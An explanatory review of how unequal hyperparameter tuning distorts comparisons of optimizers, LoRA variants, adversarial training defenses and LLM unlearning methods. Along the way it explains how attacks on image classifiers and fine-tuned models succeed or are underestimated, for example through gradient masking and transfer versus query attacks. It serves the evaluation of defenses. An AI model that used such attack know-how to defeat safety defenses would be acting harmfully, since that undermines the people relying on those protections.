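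In the first of three tuning phases, the researchers started every optimizer near the settings from its original paper and used coordinate descent to improve them. They tried all listed values of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters this way until nothing improved. In one AdamW example, a longer warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They repeated this process for six combinations of model size and data.

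In the first phase, Wen and colleagues found which hyperparameters need new values as models grow. AdamW needed new values for the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, while Muon, one of its strongest rivals, needed only a new learning rate. In the second phase, they retuned just these hyperparameters for six more combinations. In the third, they fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, because a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute. Coordinate descent can miss a better combination that requires changing two settings at once, but it gives every optimizer the same kind of search.

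To measure speedup, they fitted a curve for AdamW's loss as a function of training data and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the rival's loss. A speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much. The measure is very sensitive because loss falls so slowly as training grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, start from the relation

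loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

in which a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in compute. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore produce an impressive speedup for its rival.

Wen and colleagues found that several papers reporting a twofold speedup over AdamW had compared their new optimizers with a poorly tuned version of it. These papers used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the one reported for the new optimizers.

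| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 | Below 1.2 (average for its type) |
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

No rival optimizer achieved more than a 1.4-fold speedup over AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters and the largest amount of data, Muon no longer beat AdamW on downstream tests, averaging 66.98% against 67.15%. The SOAP paper had made the most modest speedup claim and was one of the few to run a separate hyperparameter search for the baseline.

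Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with proper shuffling. So a careful search can still produce a weak baseline if something else in the setup is wrong.

The ranking of methods can also change during a run. Loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls toward the end of training, so Wen and colleagues compare only finished runs. A comparison halfway through would favor configurations that improve quickly at first and then stall.

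### Why the same settings are not equal treatment

Many of the earlier papers gave AdamW and the new optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, another rival, and 0.1 for AdamW. The update rules suggest why:

AdamW: new w = w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Lion: new w = w − η · sign(m) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay (Lion's m is a slightly different average). AdamW's fraction is usually well inside the range −1 to 1, while Lion moves every weight by the full η, so Lion tends to need a smaller η. The last term multiplies η by λ, so a smaller η also weakens the decay unless λ goes up. A shared λ of 0.1 would give Lion too little decay, and a shared λ of 0.6 would give AdamW too much.

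Differences between other optimizers are even larger. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists the settings selected by a separate search for each of seven optimizers on a model with 124 million parameters. The learning rates range from 0.00044 to 0.333 and the weight decays from 0.0056 to 3.16. The highest value of each is more than 500 times the lowest, so no single pair of values could have been fair to all seven optimizers.

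Small tuning errors can change how optimizers rank, even near the best settings. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, SOAP beat MARS at SOAP's best learning rate, but doubling that rate erased the lead.

### A second large benchmark with a different ranking

At almost the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested 11 optimizers with similar care. They trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best on the largest models. Wen and colleagues had not tested AdEMAMix and had found that MARS finished behind Muon.

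Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 to 260,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used batches smaller than 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce noise. This explanation is consistent with AdEMAMix doing well with small batches, but MARS did poorly at Semenov and colleagues' smallest batch size and improved as batches grew. Batch size also cannot explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens.

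Tuning is a better explanation for the results on the largest models. Semenov and colleagues carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models without retuning them for every optimizer. Wen and colleagues searched more widely on models of similar size and found that the best rates were usually between 0.004 and 0.008. In Semenov and colleagues' own tests on their smallest model, SOAP and an improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest learning rate tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Choi and colleagues had guarded against this problem by checking that no winning value lay at the edge of its search space.

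The two benchmarks also disagree about how much to trust SOAP's original paper. Semenov and colleagues traced some of its settings to popular training software, including a very small weight decay and a learning rate that never fell below a tenth of its peak. After they changed these settings and removed an extra loss term, AdamW overtook SOAP on a model with 583 million parameters. Both groups set out to tune every method carefully, but they reached different rankings because each had to decide which settings to search and which to carry over from smaller models.

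### The part of the gain that survives

Even after retuning, AdamW is not the fastest optimizer. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the fastest were all matrix-based. AdamW scales the gradient separately for each weight, whereas Muon, SOAP and similar methods treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and transform its gradient by matrix multiplication. Four quite different matrix-based methods gave a speedup of about 1.3 over AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters. Wen and colleagues note that AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, also found an advantage for matrix-based methods.

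Later studies confirm the gain but disagree about its size. Wen and colleagues saw it shrink as models grew, and their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues think a tuning error caused the shrinkage. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related method called Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times, close to Wen and colleagues' figure.

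Both groups had to extrapolate from small models, so the dispute depends on whose settings suit Muon in large models. Qiu and colleagues tested their settings on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and no change helped any of the four optimizers. Wen and colleagues ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their predictions, but only for AdamW. This favors Qiu and colleagues' explanation but doesn't settle the dispute, because they trained every model at the same ratio of data to parameters and used smaller batches.

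*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which adopts Wen and colleagues' setup, again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that controls the size of the weight matrices instead of using weight decay gained 20 to 30%. The largest test, at 8 billion parameters, also favored the modified Muon, but used manually chosen hyperparameters for both optimizers. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports larger gains, with AdamW needing 1.4 to 1.7 times as much data as Muon across most of the training lengths tested. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which tunes the learning rate separately for each model size and amount of data, also found that Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW.

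Whether a gain of this size is useful also depends on whether the two methods are given equal data or equal computing time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 configurations each of AdamW and Muon on very small models, then ran the best of each with five matched seeds. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal computing time, AdamW was better on both language models, because the basic version of Muon spent more than half its training time on the optimizer's own calculations. Faster implementations and larger models would reduce that share.

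Akhtar and colleagues also estimated the effect of running fewer trials. They drew configurations at random from the 23 and measured how far the best one drawn fell short of the best of all 23.

| Configurations tried | AdamW shortfall | Muon shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon lost more from light tuning, so a very small tuning budget would have disadvantaged it even if every optimizer had received the same budget. These figures depend on which 23 configurations were in each pool. A pool with fewer bad settings for Muon would have made it look easier to tune.

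### LoRA and nine improvements on it

Fine-tuning has its own version of this story. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. For an input x, the layer computes

Wx + BAx

If a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA's matrices A and B contain only 65,536 in total. Researchers have proposed dozens of refinements of LoRA, some with very large reported gains. The DoRA paper reported a 37.2% improvement on commonsense reasoning, and the LoFT paper claimed a further 40% over DoRA.

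Lee and colleagues retested the original LoRA and nine variants. They used four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, commonsense reasoning, programming and instruction following. They searched the learning rate for every combination of model and task, with four values per factor of ten, and searched batch size and rank for some combinations. They tested all ten methods on the smallest model, where the best and worst differed by 0.84 percentage points in mathematics after tuning. On the larger models, they tested only the original and four popular variants, and the gaps in their main tests ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

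Their results for PiSSA, a LoRA variant that initializes A and B from the dominant components of W, show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. The results are math accuracies for Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Original LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
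| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 13.3% | 9.6% |

A paper that used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods could report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half, while one that used 1.1 × 10⁻³ could report that PiSSA reduces it. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, and the standard deviation across three runs is almost 0.8 for each method.

On the smallest model, the best learning rate for PiSSA was about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. Lee and colleagues explain such differences by the inverse relation between learning rate and curvature, which is easiest to see for a single weight whose error is a parabola with curvature c. At a distance d from the minimum, the gradient is cd, so one training step changes the distance to

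d − ηcd = (1 − ηc) d

A learning rate η of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2/c, every step ends farther away than it began.

Real networks have a different curvature in every direction, and the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. Lee and colleagues measured this highest curvature at the start of training and found that PiSSA's was about ten times LoRA's, in line with the tenfold difference in learning rate. For two other variants, the curvature was up to 100 times as high as LoRA's, but the best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. The explanation therefore predicts which variants need a lower learning rate better than it predicts how much lower. Lee and colleagues tested it only on variants that change the starting values of A and B. Variants that change the layer's formula or the optimizer may start with the same curvature as LoRA and diverge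 from it later.

They also audited 64 papers on LoRA variants, 54 from major conferences and journals and ten prominent or recent preprints. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one searched the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the final result, so readers cannot tell whether the search included the best settings for each method.

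In an independent study, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 language and image tasks, and found that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of the variants. Neither study rules out that some variants help. Lee and colleagues still found small differences at particular ranks. They also mention a variant they did not test, which had shown a gain of about 2% in its own paper after a thorough search of learning rates. Some variants may also have benefits that accuracy does not measure, such as less forgetting of earlier knowledge.

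### How far the analogy with safety defenses goes

The mechanism should carry over directly to safety evaluations, because safety researchers use the same hyperparameters. The LoRA results are the closest parallel, since both attacks and defenses often involve fine-tuning. PiSSA's best learning rate differs from LoRA's mainly because training starts from a different point, and a defense that changes a model's weights before release also gives an attacker a different starting point. If the defense raises the curvature tenfold, an attack could fail because its published learning rate is now too high, just as PiSSA's score fell from 20.7% at its best rate to 9.6% at ten times that rate.

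Choi and colleagues' argument about special cases can also be used as an easy check on attacks. An attack that can use any learning rate includes the same attack at a fixed rate as a special case. Likewise, an attacker who can see the weights can do everything an attacker limited to prompts can. If a paper reports a lower success rate for the stronger attacker, and noise doesn't explain the difference, the stronger attack needs more work.

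The argument that a fully tuned method should never do worse than its own special case is less reliable for defenses than for optimizers. A defense that adds a penalty to the training objective includes ordinary training as the case where the penalty's weight is zero, so a fully tuned version should never do worse, provided that researchers tune and compare it by the same measure. Someone who tunes the penalty against one attack may choose a weight that does worse than ordinary training against another. Optimizer studies can keep the measure fixed because they have no attacker trying to raise the loss.

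If Wen and colleagues report that AdamW reached a loss of 3.263, AdamW did reach that loss, and better tuning of its rivals can only make the result less impressive by comparison. A measured attack success rate, however, is only a lower bound on what a better-tuned attack could achieve. Tuning a new defense and its baselines equally, as the optimizer studies do with optimizers, corrects the comparison between them against one attack but does not show how much higher the rate could go.

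It is also harder to know when to stop tuning an attack than when to stop tuning an optimizer. Choi and colleagues could see that the best error had almost stopped improving after about 20 trials, and a slightly better setting outside their search space would not have mattered much. When an attack search levels off at 14%, either the defense works or the search space omits the settings that break it, and the curve would be flat in either case.

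How much the gains shrank in these comparisons is a poor guide to what will happen with defenses. Speedups exaggerate small differences in loss, as the 2% and 40% figures show, and attack success rates have no equivalent conversion. The LoRA variants all adapt the same pretrained models to the same data with a similar number of trainable weights, so their similar accuracy after careful tuning is unsurprising. Defenses can differ much more. A filter that blocks harmful requests and a training method that removes dangerous knowledge have no shared limit on performance, and one may remain far better than the other even after both are fully tuned.

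## Adversarial training of image classifiers under matched settings

Adversarial training is a safety defense that researchers have retested in much the same way as optimizers. It protects an image classifier against attackers who alter an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Each training step has two parts. An inner search looks for the change to the image that raises the classifier's error most, usually with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. An outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, training looks for

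min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a permitted change and L for the error. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step attack that Croce and Hein studied, which trims any change that exceeds the limit. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this score too high.

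### When to stop training

TRADES, a variant from 2019, minimizes

L(x, y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the error on the unaltered image. The second measures how much altering the image changes the classifier's predictions f, and β sets its weight. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, which researchers generally considered a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training.

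*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that standard adversarial training could match a defense that had outperformed it if training stopped earlier. This was an early and clear case of better tuning of the baseline eliminating a defense's lead. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150. Standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 56.8% shortly after the first cut, but this fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the error on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary classifiers rarely suffer from it, so researchers had become used to training for as long as possible. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

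TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues reran it, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training. But the published TRADES figure came from a model trained with early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that standard adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best stopping point, using the same network design and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. TRADES with early stopping leads standard adversarial training without it by about 8 points, but the lead disappears when both stop early.

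Rice and colleagues had picked that stopping point based on test accuracy, which could have produced a selection effect. To check, they held out 1,000 training images and used those to choose the stopping point instead. Robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set to choose. They ran this check on a smaller network than the one in the TRADES comparison, but the 0.2-point difference is tiny compared with the 8 points in question.

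They also tuned several other remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight penalties and distortions of the training images. None beat early stopping on its own. The only clear further gain came from adding images labeled by another classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

### A small difference in weight decay

Early stopping could not be the whole explanation, because TRADES had already used it and Rice and colleagues' standard training was more robust than the 2018 original even without it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, therefore reviewed the papers and code of earlier defenses. The 21 methods in their table, all tested on CIFAR-10, used batch sizes from 32 to 256 and trained for 30 to 300 passes through the data. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of standard training used early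 stopping. Thirteen methods used a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴, and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Pang and colleagues found that these seemingly trivial differences matter a great deal. The table gives their results for standard adversarial training on one network. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed, combines four attacks and is stronger than PGD alone.

| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
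|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

The highest weight decay raises accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD and almost 6 under AutoAttack. Accuracy without an attack barely changes, so anyone who tuned weight decay on ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one value over another. Rice and colleagues also varied weight decay, but they started at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and went up in factors of ten, so they never tried the lower values that most other papers used. Overfitting explains only part of the difference. Low weight decay makes a model overfit sooner, but when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting set in, the model trained with 5 × 10⁻⁴ was still more robust.

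They then retrained TRADES in the same setting as standard adversarial training. These are AutoAttack results on the same network.

| Weight decay | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's own | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ for both | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both | 52.2% | 53.8% |

With each paper's own settings, standard training is slightly ahead, in line with what Rice and colleagues reported. At either shared weight decay, TRADES leads by about 2 points. Five reruns of the retuned TRADES had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so seed noise probably doesn't explain the lead. Rice and colleagues had corrected the stopping point, which favored TRADES in the original comparison, but left another inequality that favored the baseline. TRADES seems to be the better method on CIFAR-10, but by much less than 8 points.

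Changing only the weight decay also put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for models trained without extra data, with 54.4% against a previous best of 53.7%. That comparison is unequal too. On a smaller network, retuned TRADES beat a 2020 method called Friendly Adversarial Training by 53.9% to 53.5%, but Pang and colleagues took the older method's score from the leaderboard. Their own table lists that method with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it had not been given the same correction.

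### Whether one common setting is fair

Pang and colleagues recommend a common baseline setting for CIFAR-10, with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 128. They chose it mainly through experiments on standard adversarial training, and other methods benefit from it to different degrees. Raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for standard adversarial training and 2.9 for TRADES, but only 1.4 for FreeAT and 1.1 for FastAT, two versions of adversarial training that need less compute. FreeAT trails standard adversarial training by 4.5 points when both use the lower weight decay and by 6.5 when both use the higher one. Neither comparison shows how the methods would rank if each used its own best weight decay.

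Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that no single setting works well everywhere, because robustness depends on a few key hyperparameters in complicated ways. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested 19,208 configurations on three networks. In one set of tests, the networks trained first on ordinary images and then on attacked ones. Allowing the two phases to have different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum reduced the lowest error under attack by an average of 5% in relative terms. The configurations that gained most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the second phase. A defense applied to a finished model may therefore need different settings from one that trains from scratch. The average gain is modest, though, and some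 of it may come from choosing the best of 2,560 configurations instead of 320.

Sharing basic settings has nonetheless become a normal way to show that a comparison is fair. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) ran its baselines with the proposed method's learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and took their other hyperparameters from the baselines' original papers. As in the optimizer comparisons, this can favor the new method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) used Pang and colleagues' training schedule for some of its tests, which is easier to defend because outsiders chose the schedule.

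*SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, reversed the usual imbalance in tuning effort. It spent at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning its own method, and it kept its own hyperparameters fixed across datasets and networks while adjusting those of the baselines where necessary.

A few researchers have tuned every combination separately. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets and optimized the hyperparameters for each combination, whereas earlier benchmarks had used the same settings for all of them. TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, especially on large networks. Pang and colleagues trained networks from scratch instead of fine-tuning them, but they also found that TRADES did better than standard adversarial training, so the shared weight decay probably did not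 distort that ranking.

### Tuning against the wrong attack

Even separate tuning gives misleading results if the attack used to score the trials is too weak. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) varied β on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, and averaged the results over three runs.

| β | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
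|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

The three values of β look about equally robust under PGD. A researcher who tuned with PGD would naturally choose β = 1, which gains 7 points of ordinary accuracy over β = 6 and appears to give up almost no robustness. But under AutoAttack, robust accuracy is nearly 20 points lower with β = 1 than with β = 6.

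The cause is gradient masking. TRADES trains a model to give the same predictions before and after an attack, and some models learn to do this with a loss surface so jagged that PGD can't find a useful direction. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that tries random changes and needs no gradient, easily finds attacks that PGD misses.

The seed alone can determine whether the problem occurs. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, 7 of 10 runs had it. Li and colleagues compare two runs that differ only in their seeds. One scored 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack, and the other 24.4% and 20.3%. This is worse than an ordinary selection effect, because choosing the seed with the higher PGD score would have given a model about half as robust as the other under AutoAttack.

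Most published TRADES results are probably unaffected by this problem. The usual β is 6, and at that value only one run in ten failed with a batch size of 128 and none failed with larger batches. On CIFAR-10, the only failure was one run in six at β = 1. But the problem is another reason to doubt common settings. Pang and colleagues' batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.1 work well on CIFAR-10, but all ten runs with those values failed on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and no cuts to the learning rate.

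Pang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with standard adversarial training. Weakening the inner search for adversarial examples early in training raised one network's accuracy on unattacked images from 86.1% to 88.3%. Robust accuracy fell by half a point under PGD but by 2 points under AutoAttack.

In these cases, a stronger attack shows which setting is best, because PGD and AutoAttack represent the same attacker. When defenders face different kinds of attacker, there may be no single best setting. Zimmer and Karame, who found the opposite learning-rate effects described earlier, used ordinary training without attacked images. Their transfer attack prepares images on ten substitute models, and their query attack allows up to 500 queries to the target model. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a single network.

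| Learning rate | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness. Training with a low learning rate produces a classifier whose error changes abruptly as the image changes. Its gradients have little in common with those of the substitutes, so images that fool the substitutes often fail against it. The abruptness also helps an attacker who can query the model, because a smaller change to the image is enough to change the predicted label.

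A researcher using this table would choose 0.0001 when tuning against transfer attacks and 0.1 when tuning against query attacks. Equal tuning budgets don't solve this problem. If researchers give two defenses 50 trials each and score every trial with transfer attacks, both will be tuned for transfer attacks, and their ranking may reverse when the attacker can send queries.

The protection at low learning rates may also come partly from the attack's settings. Zimmer and Karame trained all ten substitutes at default settings, so a target with an unusual learning rate differs from all of them. An attacker who guessed that the target used a low learning rate could train substitutes at low rates too, and might recover much of the lost success.

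They also searched 100 configurations for a compromise, scoring each by its accuracy without an attack and by the lower of its two robust accuracies. The network they recommend has 51% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. Adversarially trained networks reached about 69% and 68%, with nearly the same accuracy without an attack. Tuning ordinary training takes little compute and gives a partial defense, but in these tests it was far less robust than adversarial training, which can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

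### Image benchmarks in 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that it lists 186 adversarially trained models in four tracks. The largest track, CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, has 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust classifies 75.3% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. *Auto-ART* (2026) reruns ten models from this track with checks for gradient masking and other measures of how much an image is changed.

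A standard attack stops authors from choosing a weak attack for their own defense, but it doesn't control for differences in training. RobustBench ranks finished models, which differ in network, extra data and training settings, so a higher rank doesn't show that the defense itself is better. For example, the retuned TRADES ranked first on the earlier AutoAttack leaderboard after a change to its weight decay, with no change to the defense method.

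The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered images a model lost by being defended. Bunzel compared each entry in the largest track with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images. For more than half of all 186 models, there was no published figure for an ordinary classifier of exactly the same design, so Bunzel used a related one. The ordinary figures come from public model collections and from the papers that introduced each design, so different people tuned the ordinary and defended classifiers, in different setups.

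## Unlearning and safe fine-tuning when each method is tuned separately

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model so that an attacker has nothing to extract, whereas adversarial training tries to make the model resist attacks. Researchers give an unlearning method two sets of examples: a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. These goals conflict because the same weights hold both kinds of knowledge. Training too aggressively against the forget set damages knowledge the model should keep, while training too gently leaves the unwanted knowledge in place. The learning rate strongly affects this balance.

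Gradient difference, one of the older methods, minimizes

−L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

where L is the model's ordinary prediction error and λ is the weight given to the retain set. The minus sign makes training raise the error on the forget set. KL minimization keeps the first term but replaces the second with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization) changes the first term so that its push weakens as the unwanted answers become unlikely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations toward a random vector on forget examples and holds them near their original values on retain examples.

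### Nine methods with separate searches

RMU and KL minimization switched places when Chew and colleagues changed the learning rate that both methods shared. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, RMU won clearly at 10⁻⁵, where KL minimization seemed to have no effect. KL minimization won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

That test is part of GEMMU, a benchmark that Chew and colleagues released in October 2026. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. A model must forget some of these and remember the others. Each subject has five examples for unlearning and ten for testing, and the test examples use different images and reworded questions. The score is average performance on the retain test minus average performance on the forget test, so higher is better.

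Chew and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in such models. Five used the same settings for every method, two chose settings separately for each method, and one did not list its settings. For GEMMU, Chew and colleagues tuned each of nine methods separately. They tried four learning rates for most methods, and also tried three values of a second hyperparameter for NPO, RMU and one other. The scores below are calculated from their results and cover seven of the nine methods.

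| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rank | Qwen3-VL-8B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | 1 | 53.6 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 4 | 59.0 | 1 |
| IDK | 34.4 | 2 | 31.4 | 3 |
| KL minimization | 34.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 7 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 5 | 31.3 | 4 |
| MANU | 4.2 | 6 | 21.6 | 5 |
| NPO | −0.1 | 9 | −1.2 | 9 |

SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know". MANU, a 2025 method, removes neurons that matter mainly for the forget set.

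MANU beat gradient difference on one of the five benchmarks with shared settings, but it is far behind on GEMMU. Better tuning may explain part of this change, but GEMMU also corrects two other problems that Chew and colleagues identify in earlier benchmarks. First, many benchmarks test a model on the same examples used for unlearning, so a model that has only learned to fail on particular photographs of a tower appears to have forgotten the tower. Second, most benchmarks use invented facts, which researchers teach the model shortly before trying to remove them. NPO erased most of this newly taught knowledge within one pass through the data, but knowledge from the model's original training faded much more slowly. Chew and colleagues ran all their experiments on GEMMU's own data, so they cannot say how much of MANU's decline comes from tuning. The reversal between RMU and KL minimization is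 clearer evidence of the effect of tuning because only the learning rate changed.

The separate searches were small and probably left some methods under-tuned. In 11 of the 16 learning-rate searches, the best value was the highest one tried, which is the warning sign that Choi and colleagues checked for. The result for KL minimization on Qwen is the most doubtful. Its search stopped at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the rate that worked on LLaVA, and the chosen configuration removed only about 3% of the targeted knowledge. Its seventh place may therefore result from the error that the benchmark was designed to correct. Gradient difference may also be underrated on Qwen, because its search there stopped at 10⁻⁵, a fifth of its best rate on LLaVA.

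Chew and colleagues had only five training examples per concept, too few to set any aside for validation, so they chose configurations by performance on the training examples, the kind of score they criticize others for reporting. This kept the test data out of the search, but it may have favored configurations that generalize poorly. They also used a single random seed, so IDK's lead of 0.4 points over KL minimization on LLaVA means little. Gradient difference leads by 26 points, which seed noise is unlikely to explain.

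GEMMU's scoring favors gradient difference because the method's second term trains the model on the correct answers for the retain set, and the test asks about the same facts in different words. On fill-in-the-blank questions with images, LLaVA's retain accuracy rose from 40% before unlearning to 55% afterward. KL minimization has less room to gain this way because it keeps the model close to its original predictions. But gradient difference also cut retain accuracy on multiple-choice image questions from 72% to 48%. Chew and colleagues conclude that none of the nine methods solves the task.

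The mix of questions also affects how the methods rank. After RMU, Qwen correctly answered 2.5% of multiple-choice questions about the concepts it was meant to forget when it had to recognize them in an image, but 84% when the text named them. RMU had stopped Qwen from connecting the images to what it knew, but hadn't removed the knowledge. If only the image questions counted, RMU would beat gradient difference on Qwen by 63 points to 51.

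### The score that guides the search

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of score even when tuning is nearly equal. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, a text benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They first trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on all the authors, then used each method to make it forget a tenth of them. They allotted each method 27 tuning trials, but the search spaces they list range from 20 configurations, for gradient difference, to 27.

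They chose each method's configuration by the harmonic mean of two scores, one for how completely the model forgot and one for how useful it remained. The harmonic mean of a and b is

2ab / (a + b)

which is low if either score is low. Their final ranking added a third score, for privacy. It measures how well an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data, compared with a model trained without that set. Forgetting too much also hurts privacy, because a model that does abnormally badly on certain examples reveals that someone tried to remove them.

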